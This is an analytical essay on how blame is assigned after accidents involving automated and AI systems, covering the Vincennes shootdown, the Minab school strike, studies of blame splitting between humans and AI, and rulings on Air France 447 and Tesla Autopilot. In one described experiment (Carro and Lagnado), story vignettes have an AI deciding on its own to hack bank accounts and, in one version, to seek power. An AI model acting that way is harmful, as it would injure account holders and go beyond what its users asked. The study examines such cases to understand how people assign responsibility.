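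The phrase "reasonably available" is hard to apply when a machine supplies the information. A platform that merges hundreds of sources makes nearly everything available in principle, but a commander sees only what appears on the screen. Applying the phrase to the whole database would blame the commander for missing facts that no human could have found in time, while applying it only to the screen would excuse everyone who relied on a badly designed display.

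The system's reliability is also relevant information. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that the treaty duty to verify targets must include precautions to ensure that an AI system is accurate. JusticeInfo's *AI, international law, and the Minab test* goes further, arguing that errors become harder to call reasonable as they become frequent, and that deliberate use of a system with known flaws could imply an indirect intent to attack civilians. The first claim is sound, but the second would make nearly every commander a suspect, since human analysts also have known error rates. A known flaw is better evidence of recklessness than of intent, and only if the commander did nothing to guard against it.

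### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its crew mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an attacking F-14 fighter. The ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people aboard. Its computerised combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft automatically and kept records, so the inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare what the crew said with those records.

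The system's data correctly showed the airliner climbing on an ordinary commercial route, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude, which someone had to read from a smaller console and call out. The inquiry recommended adding altitude to the large screens. It also found that an operator's equipment settings had probably caused him to pick up a military identification signal from a different aircraft on the ground.

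The inquiry attributed the false reports to stress, fixation on the task and what it called "scenario fulfillment", in which others unconsciously interpreted the data to fit after someone identified the plane as an F-14. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

The inquiry concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information his crew gave him. The Defense Secretary, Frank Carlucci, rejected a proposed letter of censure for the officer coordinating air defence, and nobody was disciplined. The inquiry read "available information" narrowly, because the correct altitude was in the ship's computers throughout. Hindsight makes the error look simpler than it was, since an investigator can study the recordings for days. However, the captain of a nearby American frigate, the USS *Sides*, had judged the aircraft not to be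 a threat before the missiles were fired, so his judgement was free of hindsight, though his ship was not exchanging fire with gunboats.

An inquiry that looks only at the moment of a commander's decision can miss how he came to face it. *Newsweek* reported in 1992 that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), also in *Newsweek*, says the investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

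### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from 156 to at least 175. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and American records still listed the site as military.

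The fullest account comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation, who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Satellite images showed walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and painted walls in 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The uncorrected entry went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and recommends targets. Work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale information, and the officials could not explain why. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-protection teams by about 90%, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

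Other accounts assign fault differently. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that former military officials blamed humans and not AI, and that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications. Central Command, which ran the attack, says that people make the final decisions. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school by itself. These accounts are compatible, because software can pass on a human error unchanged and still make it more dangerous by shortening the time in which someone might notice it.

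A United Nations fact-finding mission reached the harshest conclusion on 17 September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission said US forces acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, did not verify it adequately, and knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. It called this reckless and more than negligent.

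Lawyers disagree about how much knowledge a war crime requires. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, points out that an attack can violate the law of war without being a war crime. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, thinks the strike appears to have broken the rules against attacking civilians and civilian buildings, but would be the war crime of attacking them only if the attackers intended it and had the required knowledge. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that recklessness may be enough. The dispute over what staff knew matters as much as the legal one. Staff who wrongly assumed that Maven would catch old data may have been negligent, whereas staff who went ahead knowing that nobody had checked the building look reckless.

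Hindsight distorts some of the evidence more than the rest. The analyst's note from 2019 looks damning now, but its weight depends on how many similar notes were in the same system. The painted walls are easier to recognise as a school's once one knows it is a school. But identifying the school required no prediction, because it had its own website and its pitch was visible from space. If a fresh look at the imagery took 15 minutes a target, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or ten hours for 25 analysts. Time pressure is a better excuse for those analysts than for whoever set the schedule.

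Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person quoted in the Los Angeles Times. The change shows that such a check was possible, but not that leaving it out earlier was careless. American civil courts don't admit later improvements as proof of negligence, partly so that people aren't afraid to make them.

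The Pentagon had still not released the full American investigation by 26 November, according to O'Connor. The investigation began in March, and officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. In July President Trump said he doubted that anybody would ever be able to say what happened. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the UN report, which is not legally binding. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Iranian television, says that Iran has started proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

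### Which remedies work

Telling people to disregard the outcome has done little to reduce its effect on their judgement. Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes a third version of Kamin and Rachlinski's trial, in which the judge warned participants that it is hard to judge how likely an event was after it has happened. The warning made no significant difference.

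Asking people to give reasons for other possibilities has worked better. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave a case history to 194 neuropsychologists. Those who had to write down a reason each possible diagnosis might be correct showed less hindsight bias than the rest. A judge could ask jurors to list reasons a careful radiologist might have read the spot as a scar.

In a split trial, the jury decides on fault before it hears about the injuries. In a 1990 experiment with mock juries and a toxic-chemical lawsuit, Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens found that separating the issues made verdicts for the injured side less likely, although the awards were larger when that side won. The result does not show which verdicts were more accurate. Splitting also hides only part of the outcome, since jurors who don't know whether the patient died still know that someone is suing over a missed tumour.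 It should therefore reduce outcome bias more than hindsight bias.

Withholding the outcome removes both biases and can change the judgement considerably, as the planning-hearing group in the drawbridge experiment shows. A court can't hide the lawsuit from a jury, but it can hide the outcome from expert witnesses. For example, 20 radiologists could read the disputed scan mixed in with 50 ordinary ones, all with the software's flags shown. If 14 of them dismissed the flag on the left lung, it would be hard to call the defendant's reading careless. The batch would need a realistic share of tumours and false flags, because readers who suspect a test look harder than they would on a normal shift.

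Judges may be better at ignoring outcomes when they apply detailed rules. In an experiment with 900 American judges, Jeffrey Rachlinski, Chris Guthrie and Andrew Wistrich found that knowing a search had found evidence hardly changed the judges' rulings on whether the police had good enough grounds for it. Negligence law has few rules that specific. A hospital could create one by deciding in advance how quickly its nurses must answer an alert. An adjudicator could then compare the nurse's 20 minutes with a limit set without her patient in mind. The limit would be fair only if the people who set it had taken the 14 alerts a day into account.

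## How blame changes when the partner is a machine and not a person

If the radiologist and a colleague sign a joint report that misses a tumour, and nobody can tell which of them made the mistake, an adjudicator might well blame them equally. Psychologists have tested whether her share of the blame changes when software replaces the colleague and everything else stays the same, and there are good reasons to expect either answer.

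One prediction is that people will blame the machine, because they lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same error. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies in which participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers, even though some situations were harder for the car and others for the person. People also tend to shift blame away from themselves, and a machine can't dispute it.

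The other prediction is that the person will get more of the blame, because nobody can punish a machine or make it feel sorry. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which a human, a corporation or a robot decided to use a fertiliser that polluted groundwater. Participants blamed the robot to some degree, but less than the human or the corporation.

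If the machine takes less blame, the rest may fall on the people around it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested this with mock jurors, who read about harms such as a leaked manuscript and lost business data. When the jurors could assign fault to the AI system, 36% did so in at least one story. The jurors were then told that an AI is not a legal person and asked to divide the fault again between the victim, the AI's user and the company that deployed it. The company could have taken the AI's whole share, but in 71 of 97 answers some of it went to the user or the victim. Most of those changes were no larger than if the jurors had scaled up everyone's share in proportion. In about a quarter of the answers, the user or the victim gained more than that.

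### A lending mistake that nobody could trace

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) directly compared human and AI partners in four experiments with 1,801 online participants. Each participant read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. In some versions both members were people, and in the others one was an AI system. The bank found that the team had made a mistake, but participants did not learn which member was at fault.

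Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the story's main character. In the "self" versions, participants imagined themselves as this character, working at the bank. In the "other" versions, the character was an employee, called Jo in one story. The table shows the average share given to the main character.

| Experiment | Person judged | Mistake | Human partner | AI partner | Difference |
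|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Self | Discriminatory lending | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 (602 people) | Other | Falsified financial information | 51.4 | 64.6 | 13.2 |
| 2 | Other | Wrong file numbers | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| 3 (296 people) | Self | Loans that customers couldn't repay | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| 4 (601 people) | Other | Discriminatory lending | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | Self | Discriminatory lending | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |

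The human's share of responsibility was higher with an AI partner in all six comparisons. The paper's overview puts the largest difference at 14 points, but it gives one of the averages behind it as both 65.59 and 64.59, and only the lower figure fits the overall effect it reports. The size of the shift depended little on how serious the mistake was. A filing error that cost another team some overtime shifted almost as much responsibility to the human as falsified records did.

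The fourth experiment compared the self and other versions directly. Participants assigned themselves about nine points less responsibility than they assigned Jo, whichever partner was involved. But an AI partner raised their own share by about as much as it raised Jo's, so the shift doesn't come only from outsiders looking for someone to blame. In the first experiment, however, participants with an AI partner gave slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI.

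The averages also don't show how much participants disagreed. In the story about falsified records, the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread, was 10.8 with a human partner and 22.7 with an AI. Most participants split the blame almost evenly between two humans, but their answers varied much more when one member was an AI. Some probably blamed the machine even though the average moved towards the person. A jury drawn from these participants could include supporters of each prediction.

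#### Autonomy or mind

Nyilasy and colleagues think the shift happens because people see an AI as having little autonomy, or freedom to act independently. On this account, the AI carries out a narrow role, while the human can question it, override it or ask someone else. In the second experiment, participants used similar sliders to divide autonomy between the team members. The employee's share was about 53 beside a human and about 71 beside an AI. In the researchers' statistical analysis, this difference accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point shift in responsibility, which is less than half.

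The fourth experiment tested whether people excuse an AI because it seems to have less of a mind. Participants rated how well the partner could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. They rated the AI much lower than the human colleague, but these ratings did not predict how they divided the responsibility. The third experiment ruled out the explanation that AI threatens workers' self-worth, leading those who fear being replaced to try to prove their value by taking responsibility for mistakes.

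The case for autonomy over mind as the explanation for how people divide responsibility is weaker than it looks. Participants rated autonomy after they had divided responsibility, so some may have rated it to justify their first answer. They also divided autonomy between the two members, as they had divided responsibility, but rated the mind of only one member, on a different scale. Similar questions tend to produce similar answers. No experiment measured both autonomy and mind, and none varied how much autonomy the AI had.

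Other studies do suggest that perceived mind matters little. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, people who thought everyday AI systems were more capable of planning or feeling assigned them hardly any more fault (correlations of about 0.1). Avery also found only a weak link between moral capacity and fault.

Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their studies by publicly committing to hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. This left them more room to settle, even unintentionally, on the analysis that gave the best result. The consistent pattern and the public data make it unlikely that the shift came only from the choice of analysis. But every story took place in a bank, and every participant judged an imagined mistake.

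The researchers argue that an even split was the only justified answer, because the story gave no reason to blame either member. That is true if "responsible" means "made the mistake", but participants may have been thinking of role responsibility, and the slider could not separate the two meanings. A bank employee normally has a duty to supervise software but not an equal colleague. Someone who gave the employee 65 points may have meant that she should have been checking the AI, which would be a reasonable view of her job and not a bias.

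### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

Car crash scenarios offer a clearer test because they specify who did what. In five experiments, Awad, Levine and their co-researchers (2020) described a car with a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who watched and could step in. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In one type of crash, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver swerved and killed a pedestrian. In the other, the primary driver headed towards a pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake.

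Participants rated each driver separately, from 0 to 100, on blame and on causing the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. When only one driver made a mistake, participants rated that driver above 80 whether it was a human or a machine. The type of driver mattered when both made mistakes. The table gives the average ratings from the first experiment, as reported in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the research.

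| Primary driver | Secondary driver | Rating of primary driver | Rating of secondary driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The human's rating hardly depended on the partner. The machine's rating fell by 11 to 15 points when the machine shared the car with a person instead of another machine, so the person looked worse by comparison.

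These ratings can be turned into shares of the total to compare them with the bank experiments. When both drivers are human, each has half. With a machine partner, a human primary driver has 78 of 131 points, or about 59%, and a human secondary driver has 73 of 130, or 56%. The person's share rises by six to nine percentage points, close to the lower end of what Nyilasy and colleagues found. Their slider did not measure whether participants blamed the employee more or the AI less. The car ratings suggest that most of the change may come from blaming the machine less.

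The size of the effect varied a lot. The human's rating exceeded the machine's by about 17 points in each of the first two experiments and by 11 when participants read realistic newspaper articles. The gap was smallest, at 2.6 points, in the fifth experiment, which used similar articles and a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. That gap is probably real, since it ran in the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic groups.

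### When the machine only gives advice

When an AI program only advises, the decision clearly belongs to a person. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with about 200 Americans and using the records of real defendants scored by COMPAS. In one, a judge followed the advice of either an AI program or another judge, and participants rated the adviser. In the other, the program or a human judge made the decision alone.

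Participants rated eight kinds of responsibility separately. They blamed AI systems and humans to a similar degree, and held them similarly liable and causally responsible for the result. They gave humans more forward-looking responsibility, such as having the task, authority and skills to protect a defendant's rights. This fits the role-based reading of the bank experiments, which is that people expect a human to look after the outcome even when they blame both partners equally for a bad one.

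However, participants never rated the judge who followed the advice, so the study does not test Avery's finding that people blamed a judge more for following an AI than for following a human expert.

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) examined how people punish someone who has taken advice, in a preregistered experiment with real money. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice written by a person or by the AI model GPT-4. Then 633 Americans could each spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for each point spent.

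| Advice before the selfish choice | Points spent, human advice | Points spent, AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

When someone made a selfish choice without advice, evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing it. They punished less if the person had followed selfish advice and more if the person had ignored generous advice. Whether the advice came from a human or a machine made little difference, explaining less than 0.1% of the variation in punishment (partial eta squared below .001). The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of one point, so any real difference is probably smaller than that.

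The evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a single scale from 0 to 100. When the decision-maker followed selfish advice, a human adviser received 37.8 points and an AI adviser 35.7. For generous advice, the figures were 37.5 and 35.0. The decision-maker therefore received two to three more points when the adviser was an AI. The bank experiments found a much larger effect in the same direction. Here, the source of the advice explained only 0.2% to 0.4% of the variation. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison and call it exploratory.

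People said the decision-maker was slightly more responsible when a machine had the role of adviser, but they were not willing to pay to punish him more. Leib and colleagues suggest that the difference may have been too small for people to spend money on. They also point out that the responsibility question made evaluators think about both parties, while the punishment question concerned only the decision-maker.

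### Who chose the harmful act

In the advice and loan experiments, the AI did nothing worse than make a mistake or a bad suggestion. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used stories in which either a person or an AI system hacked a series of bank accounts. In some stories, one party ordered the other to make money by hacking. In others, one party asked only for money, and the other decided to hack. The person and the AI each appeared in both roles. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100.

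| Who gave the instruction | Instruction | Who hacked the accounts | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Make money by hacking | AI | 87 | 47 |
| AI | Make money by hacking | Human | 87 | 57 |
| Human | Make money | AI | 50 | 74 |
| AI | Make money | Human | 94 | 26 |

Participants blamed the AI more than the person only when the AI had picked the crime by itself. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more in either role. Ratings of causal responsibility followed the same pattern. In earlier research on pairs of people, by contrast, participants usually saw the one who carried out the act as the main cause. Carro and Lagnado attribute the difference to autonomy, since a human can refuse a criminal order, while people may assume that an AI simply obeys.

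This is better evidence that autonomy affects blame than a rating taken after the event, because the researchers changed who made the choice. But this also changed who did wrong, since a user who asks an AI to make money has done nothing illegal. Participants may have excused the user for that reason alone. In a further version, the AI chose both the goal, which was to seek power, and the method. Participants blamed it no more than when it chose only the method, which is hard to explain if more autonomy always brings more blame.

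Autonomy also can't be the whole explanation, because participants blamed a human more than an AI in every matching role. An AI that chose to hack received 74 points, and a human who made the same choice received 94.

Blame also depended on how the story described the machine. In another experiment, when the AI that chose to hack was described as a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user's request was the same. A lawyer who presents "the AI" as several interacting systems may therefore help the operator.

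### Why the results differ

The experiments mostly agree once their designs are taken into account.

| Study | Whose mistake was it? | What the AI did | How participants answered | Effect on the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Unclear | Worked as a teammate | One shared scale | 7 to 13 more points than with a human partner |
| Awad and Levine | Clear | Drove or monitored the car | Separate scales | Little change; the machine got less blame when both made mistakes |
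| Lima and colleagues | Varied; some outcomes were good | Advised or decided | Separate scales | Judge who took the advice not rated |
| Leib and colleagues | The decision-maker's own choice | Advised | Punishment; one shared scale | No change in punishment; 2 or 3 more points of responsibility |
| Carro and Lagnado | Clear | Ordered or carried out a crime | Separate scales | More blame than the AI, unless the AI chose the crime |

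The clarity of the facts probably matters most. When participants know what each party did, they mainly judge the conduct, as they did when only one driver swerved. Otherwise they have to rely on assumptions about people and machines, and they assume that the person was in charge. The AI's role also matters, because an adviser leaves the final choice with a person, while a system that acts by itself can take that choice away.

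When a single slider divides blame between the person and the machine, giving the machine less blame means giving the person more, even if nobody thinks worse of what the person did. Separate scales avoid this problem, but they don't show who would have to pay if a court divided the damages.

Franklin and colleagues found that participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers. This seems to contradict the other studies, but they compared a car driving itself with a person driving, so nobody shared control. People may blame a machine heavily when it acts alone and still see it as subordinate when a human is present. In the second car experiment, a fully automated car that failed to avoid a pedestrian received a rating of 76, while a machine that made the same mistake with a human present received 49 or 60.

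Together, the studies support a limited version of the second prediction. When it isn't clear who made a mistake, members of the public give a person a somewhat larger share of responsibility if the partner is an AI than if it is another person. The difference is about ten points out of 100 in the bank stories and much smaller in some others. It can disappear when the person's choice is clear, and the AI can get more blame than the person if it clearly chose the harm.

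The radiologist who dismissed the box on the left lung made a clear choice, so these findings give her little reason to fear extra blame because her partner was software. Mock jurors did penalize overriding a correct AI, but that penalty concerned the AI's answer, and the experiments included no human second reader for comparison. A radiologist would have more reason to worry if she signed a joint report with software and no record showed what each had contributed.

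### Whether judges and investigators would do the same

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, most recruited online. They are more like jurors than judges, regulators or accident investigators.

Professionals might reach a different result partly because the question they answer takes a different form. An English judge or a medical tribunal considers the radiologist's own conduct without first having to divide 100 points between her and a machine. The separate ratings in the car experiments are closer to that approach, and there the person's blame hardly changed with the partner. An American jury that divides fault in percentages has a task more like the bank slider, except that it cannot assign any to the software.

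Investigators also have ways to remove the uncertainty that produced the largest effects. The bank stories ended with an unexplained mistake, but the NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second. If the bank had kept a log of which applications the AI rejected and which the employee changed, participants might have judged the employee on what she did.

There is also reason to expect professionals to share the public's assumptions. Carro and Lagnado note that courts often rely on common sense to decide what legally caused a harm. Training did not stop the anaesthetists from judging care more harshly after a permanent injury. A judge who assumes that an operator could always have overruled the system makes the same inference about autonomy as the participants in the bank experiments, and is wrong when the operator lacked the time or authority to do so.

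Public opinion can also influence a case before any professional decides it. Awad and Levine describe the aftermath of a fatal crash in May 2016, in which neither a Tesla's Autopilot system nor its driver detected a white trailer against a bright sky. Press reports focused on a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this. Awad and Levine fear that juries will be too easy on manufacturers if they set the safety standards for cars with shared control, because people tend to overlook the machine's mistake when a human made one too.

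Researchers could use the method from the bank experiments to test judges or accident investigators. They could give them case files that are identical except that the operator's partner is a human colleague in half and an AI system in the other half, then compare the findings. An adjudicator can make a similar comparison in a single case by asking whether the operator's conduct would look as bad if a colleague with the same error rate had given the same advice. If it would look better, the adjudicator needs a reason for the difference, and a known flaw in the software or a duty to supervise it might be a good one.

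## How fault is divided between operator, employer and maker

An adjudicator who compares the operator only with the machine leaves out the people who designed it, bought it and decided how many staff should watch it. Their share of the fault depends on the evidence, on who is in court, and on legal rules under which the same findings can lead to very different payments.

### The moral crumple zone

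Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can protect a technology the way a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing some of the force of a crash. When a complex system fails, the person nearest to it takes the blame despite having had little control, and the system's reputation survives.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the plant's feedwater, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the reactor's water level from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there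 was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission wrote that without "human failures" the accident "would have been a minor incident". But it also found systemic problems and called for more attention to how people interact with control systems. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe and had kept the reactor running.

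Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, whose pilots stalled the plane after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The cockpit made the stall harder to understand. The plane's nose rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The two control sticks weren't linked, so neither pilot could feel that one was pulling back while the other pushed forward.

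The rules for certifying autopilots also push blame towards pilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handoff goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

Elish accepts that operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. Its display showed that it had not delivered a dose when it had, and the technicians had no way to see the error. When the story broke, newspapers blamed the computer. Months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mostly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, especially when the machine did what its designers intended.

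Elish's argument is about public and press opinion, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. The two accidents were chosen because operators took the blame, so they can't show how often this happens. Later court decisions are one way to test whether early blame lasts.

### What French courts decided about Flight 447

French prosecutors charged Air France and Airbus with manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, and the first court acquitted them in April 2023. *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (Estado de Minas, 2025) reports that the court found negligence but no certain causal link to the crash. The companies were still liable in civil law (Bir, 2026, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*). The prosecutors had asked for an acquittal, but they then appealed and argued for convictions.

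On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the 2009 Paris-Rio crash and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform airlines' crews properly. Air France had not trained its pilots for the problem or told them enough about it. The court did not rule out errors by the pilots, but the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that "nothing can be held against them" and that the first court had overlooked the causal chain in which they acted.

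The French appeal court treated the pilots' confusion as a result of the companies' failures, so that confusion could not excuse the companies. Avery's mock jurors tended to believe the reverse, that a driver's behaviour supersedes the negligence of the machine's makers. The judges also had evidence that the danger was known. *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (AP, 2026) cites AP's earlier finding that Airbus had known of problems with this type of sensor since at least 2002.

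The ruling is weaker evidence about dividing fault than its wording suggests. The pilots died in the crash and could not be tried, so the court never had to weigh a living operator's guilt against a company's. Official investigators had listed pilot error among several causes. The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, less than €1,000 for each of the 228 people killed, and both companies said they would appeal to a higher court. The judge defended the pilots almost 14 years after newspapers had blamed them.

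In a similar ruling that September, a Paris court fined the Spanish airline Swiftair the same maximum for manslaughter over an Air Algérie flight that crashed in the Sahel in 2014, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). Investigators had found that the crew did not switch on the engines' anti-icing system.

In Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged the test driver and decided not to charge Uber. French prosecutors may be more willing to charge companies, but it may also matter that the Tempe driver was alive and could be charged.

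### A jury divides the fault: Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. Autopilot's top speed on that kind of road was 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

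Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective and its warnings inadequate. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the pretrial evidence, much of it undisputed.

The evidence against McGee was strong. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He accepted that he had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also knew that Autopilot would not stop for signs and that driving safely remained his job.

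McGee believed the car would brake for a parked vehicle. Its sensors had detected the stop sign, the parked Tahoe and a pedestrian, but the car gave him no audible warning and never braked. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert.

Tesla also had a record of how McGee used the system, but did not restrict his use of it. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", which withdraw Autopilot after repeated signs of inattention. He often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the final trip he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

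According to the owner's manual, Autopilot's steering was only for highways and other limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it on Card Sound Road. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that makers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and better detect when drivers were not paying attention. Tesla did not reply to these recommendations, and it says the national road-safety regulator later rejected them.

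The plaintiffs had a harder time proving that a better design would have prevented the crash. One of their experts, Mary Cummings, conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. The other, Alan Moore, accepted that switching Autopilot off on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. The plaintiffs' case depended on the likelihood that a driver who has to steer looks up sooner.

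On 1 August 2025 the *Benavides* jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The *Benavides* jurors put less of the fault on the driver than Avery's participants did. The participants read short descriptions, while the jurors heard weeks of evidence about the maker.

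#### From percentages to money

The jury first valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, as Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* reports. These compensatory damages are meant to make up for the loss. In Florida, a defendant usually pays only its own percentage:

$129 million × 33% = $42.57 million

The other $86.43 million was McGee's share. He had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, so they could not collect it from him or from Tesla. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to about $243 million. To award these, the jury needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence by the company.

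The same split of fault could have produced very different payments elsewhere. The table uses the example of an injured person with $10 million in losses, a driver 67% at fault and a maker 33% at fault.

| Injured person | Rule | The maker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Each defendant pays its own share | $3.3 million |
| Bystander | Any defendant can be made to pay everything | Up to $10 million, with a claim against the driver for the rest |
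| The driver | Compensation falls in proportion to fault | $3.3 million |
| The driver | No compensation for someone mostly at fault | Nothing |

The last rule, or something close to it, applies in most American states. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, so the usual lawsuit would have ended with no payment. Small differences in blame matter most near the halfway point. A driver with $10 million in losses receives $5.5 million if 45% at fault, but nothing if 55% at fault. That ten-point difference is roughly the extra responsibility that people in the bank experiments assigned to a human whose partner was an AI.

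#### The ruling of February 2026 and the appeal

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. In a motion filed that August, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. It also argued that the jurors had heard prejudicial evidence about Elon Musk's predictions, other accidents and Tesla's handling of the crash data. Bloom refused, and in a ruling made public on 20 February 2026 she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

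Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups supported Tesla in the US Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that the plaintiffs wanted three features that were not standard in 2019: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for objects outside the car's lane. They say Tesla was liable for leaving these out only because it had offered Autopilot at all, so the verdict would discourage companies from introducing safety features. They also warn that jurors with hindsight will judge old designs by new standards.

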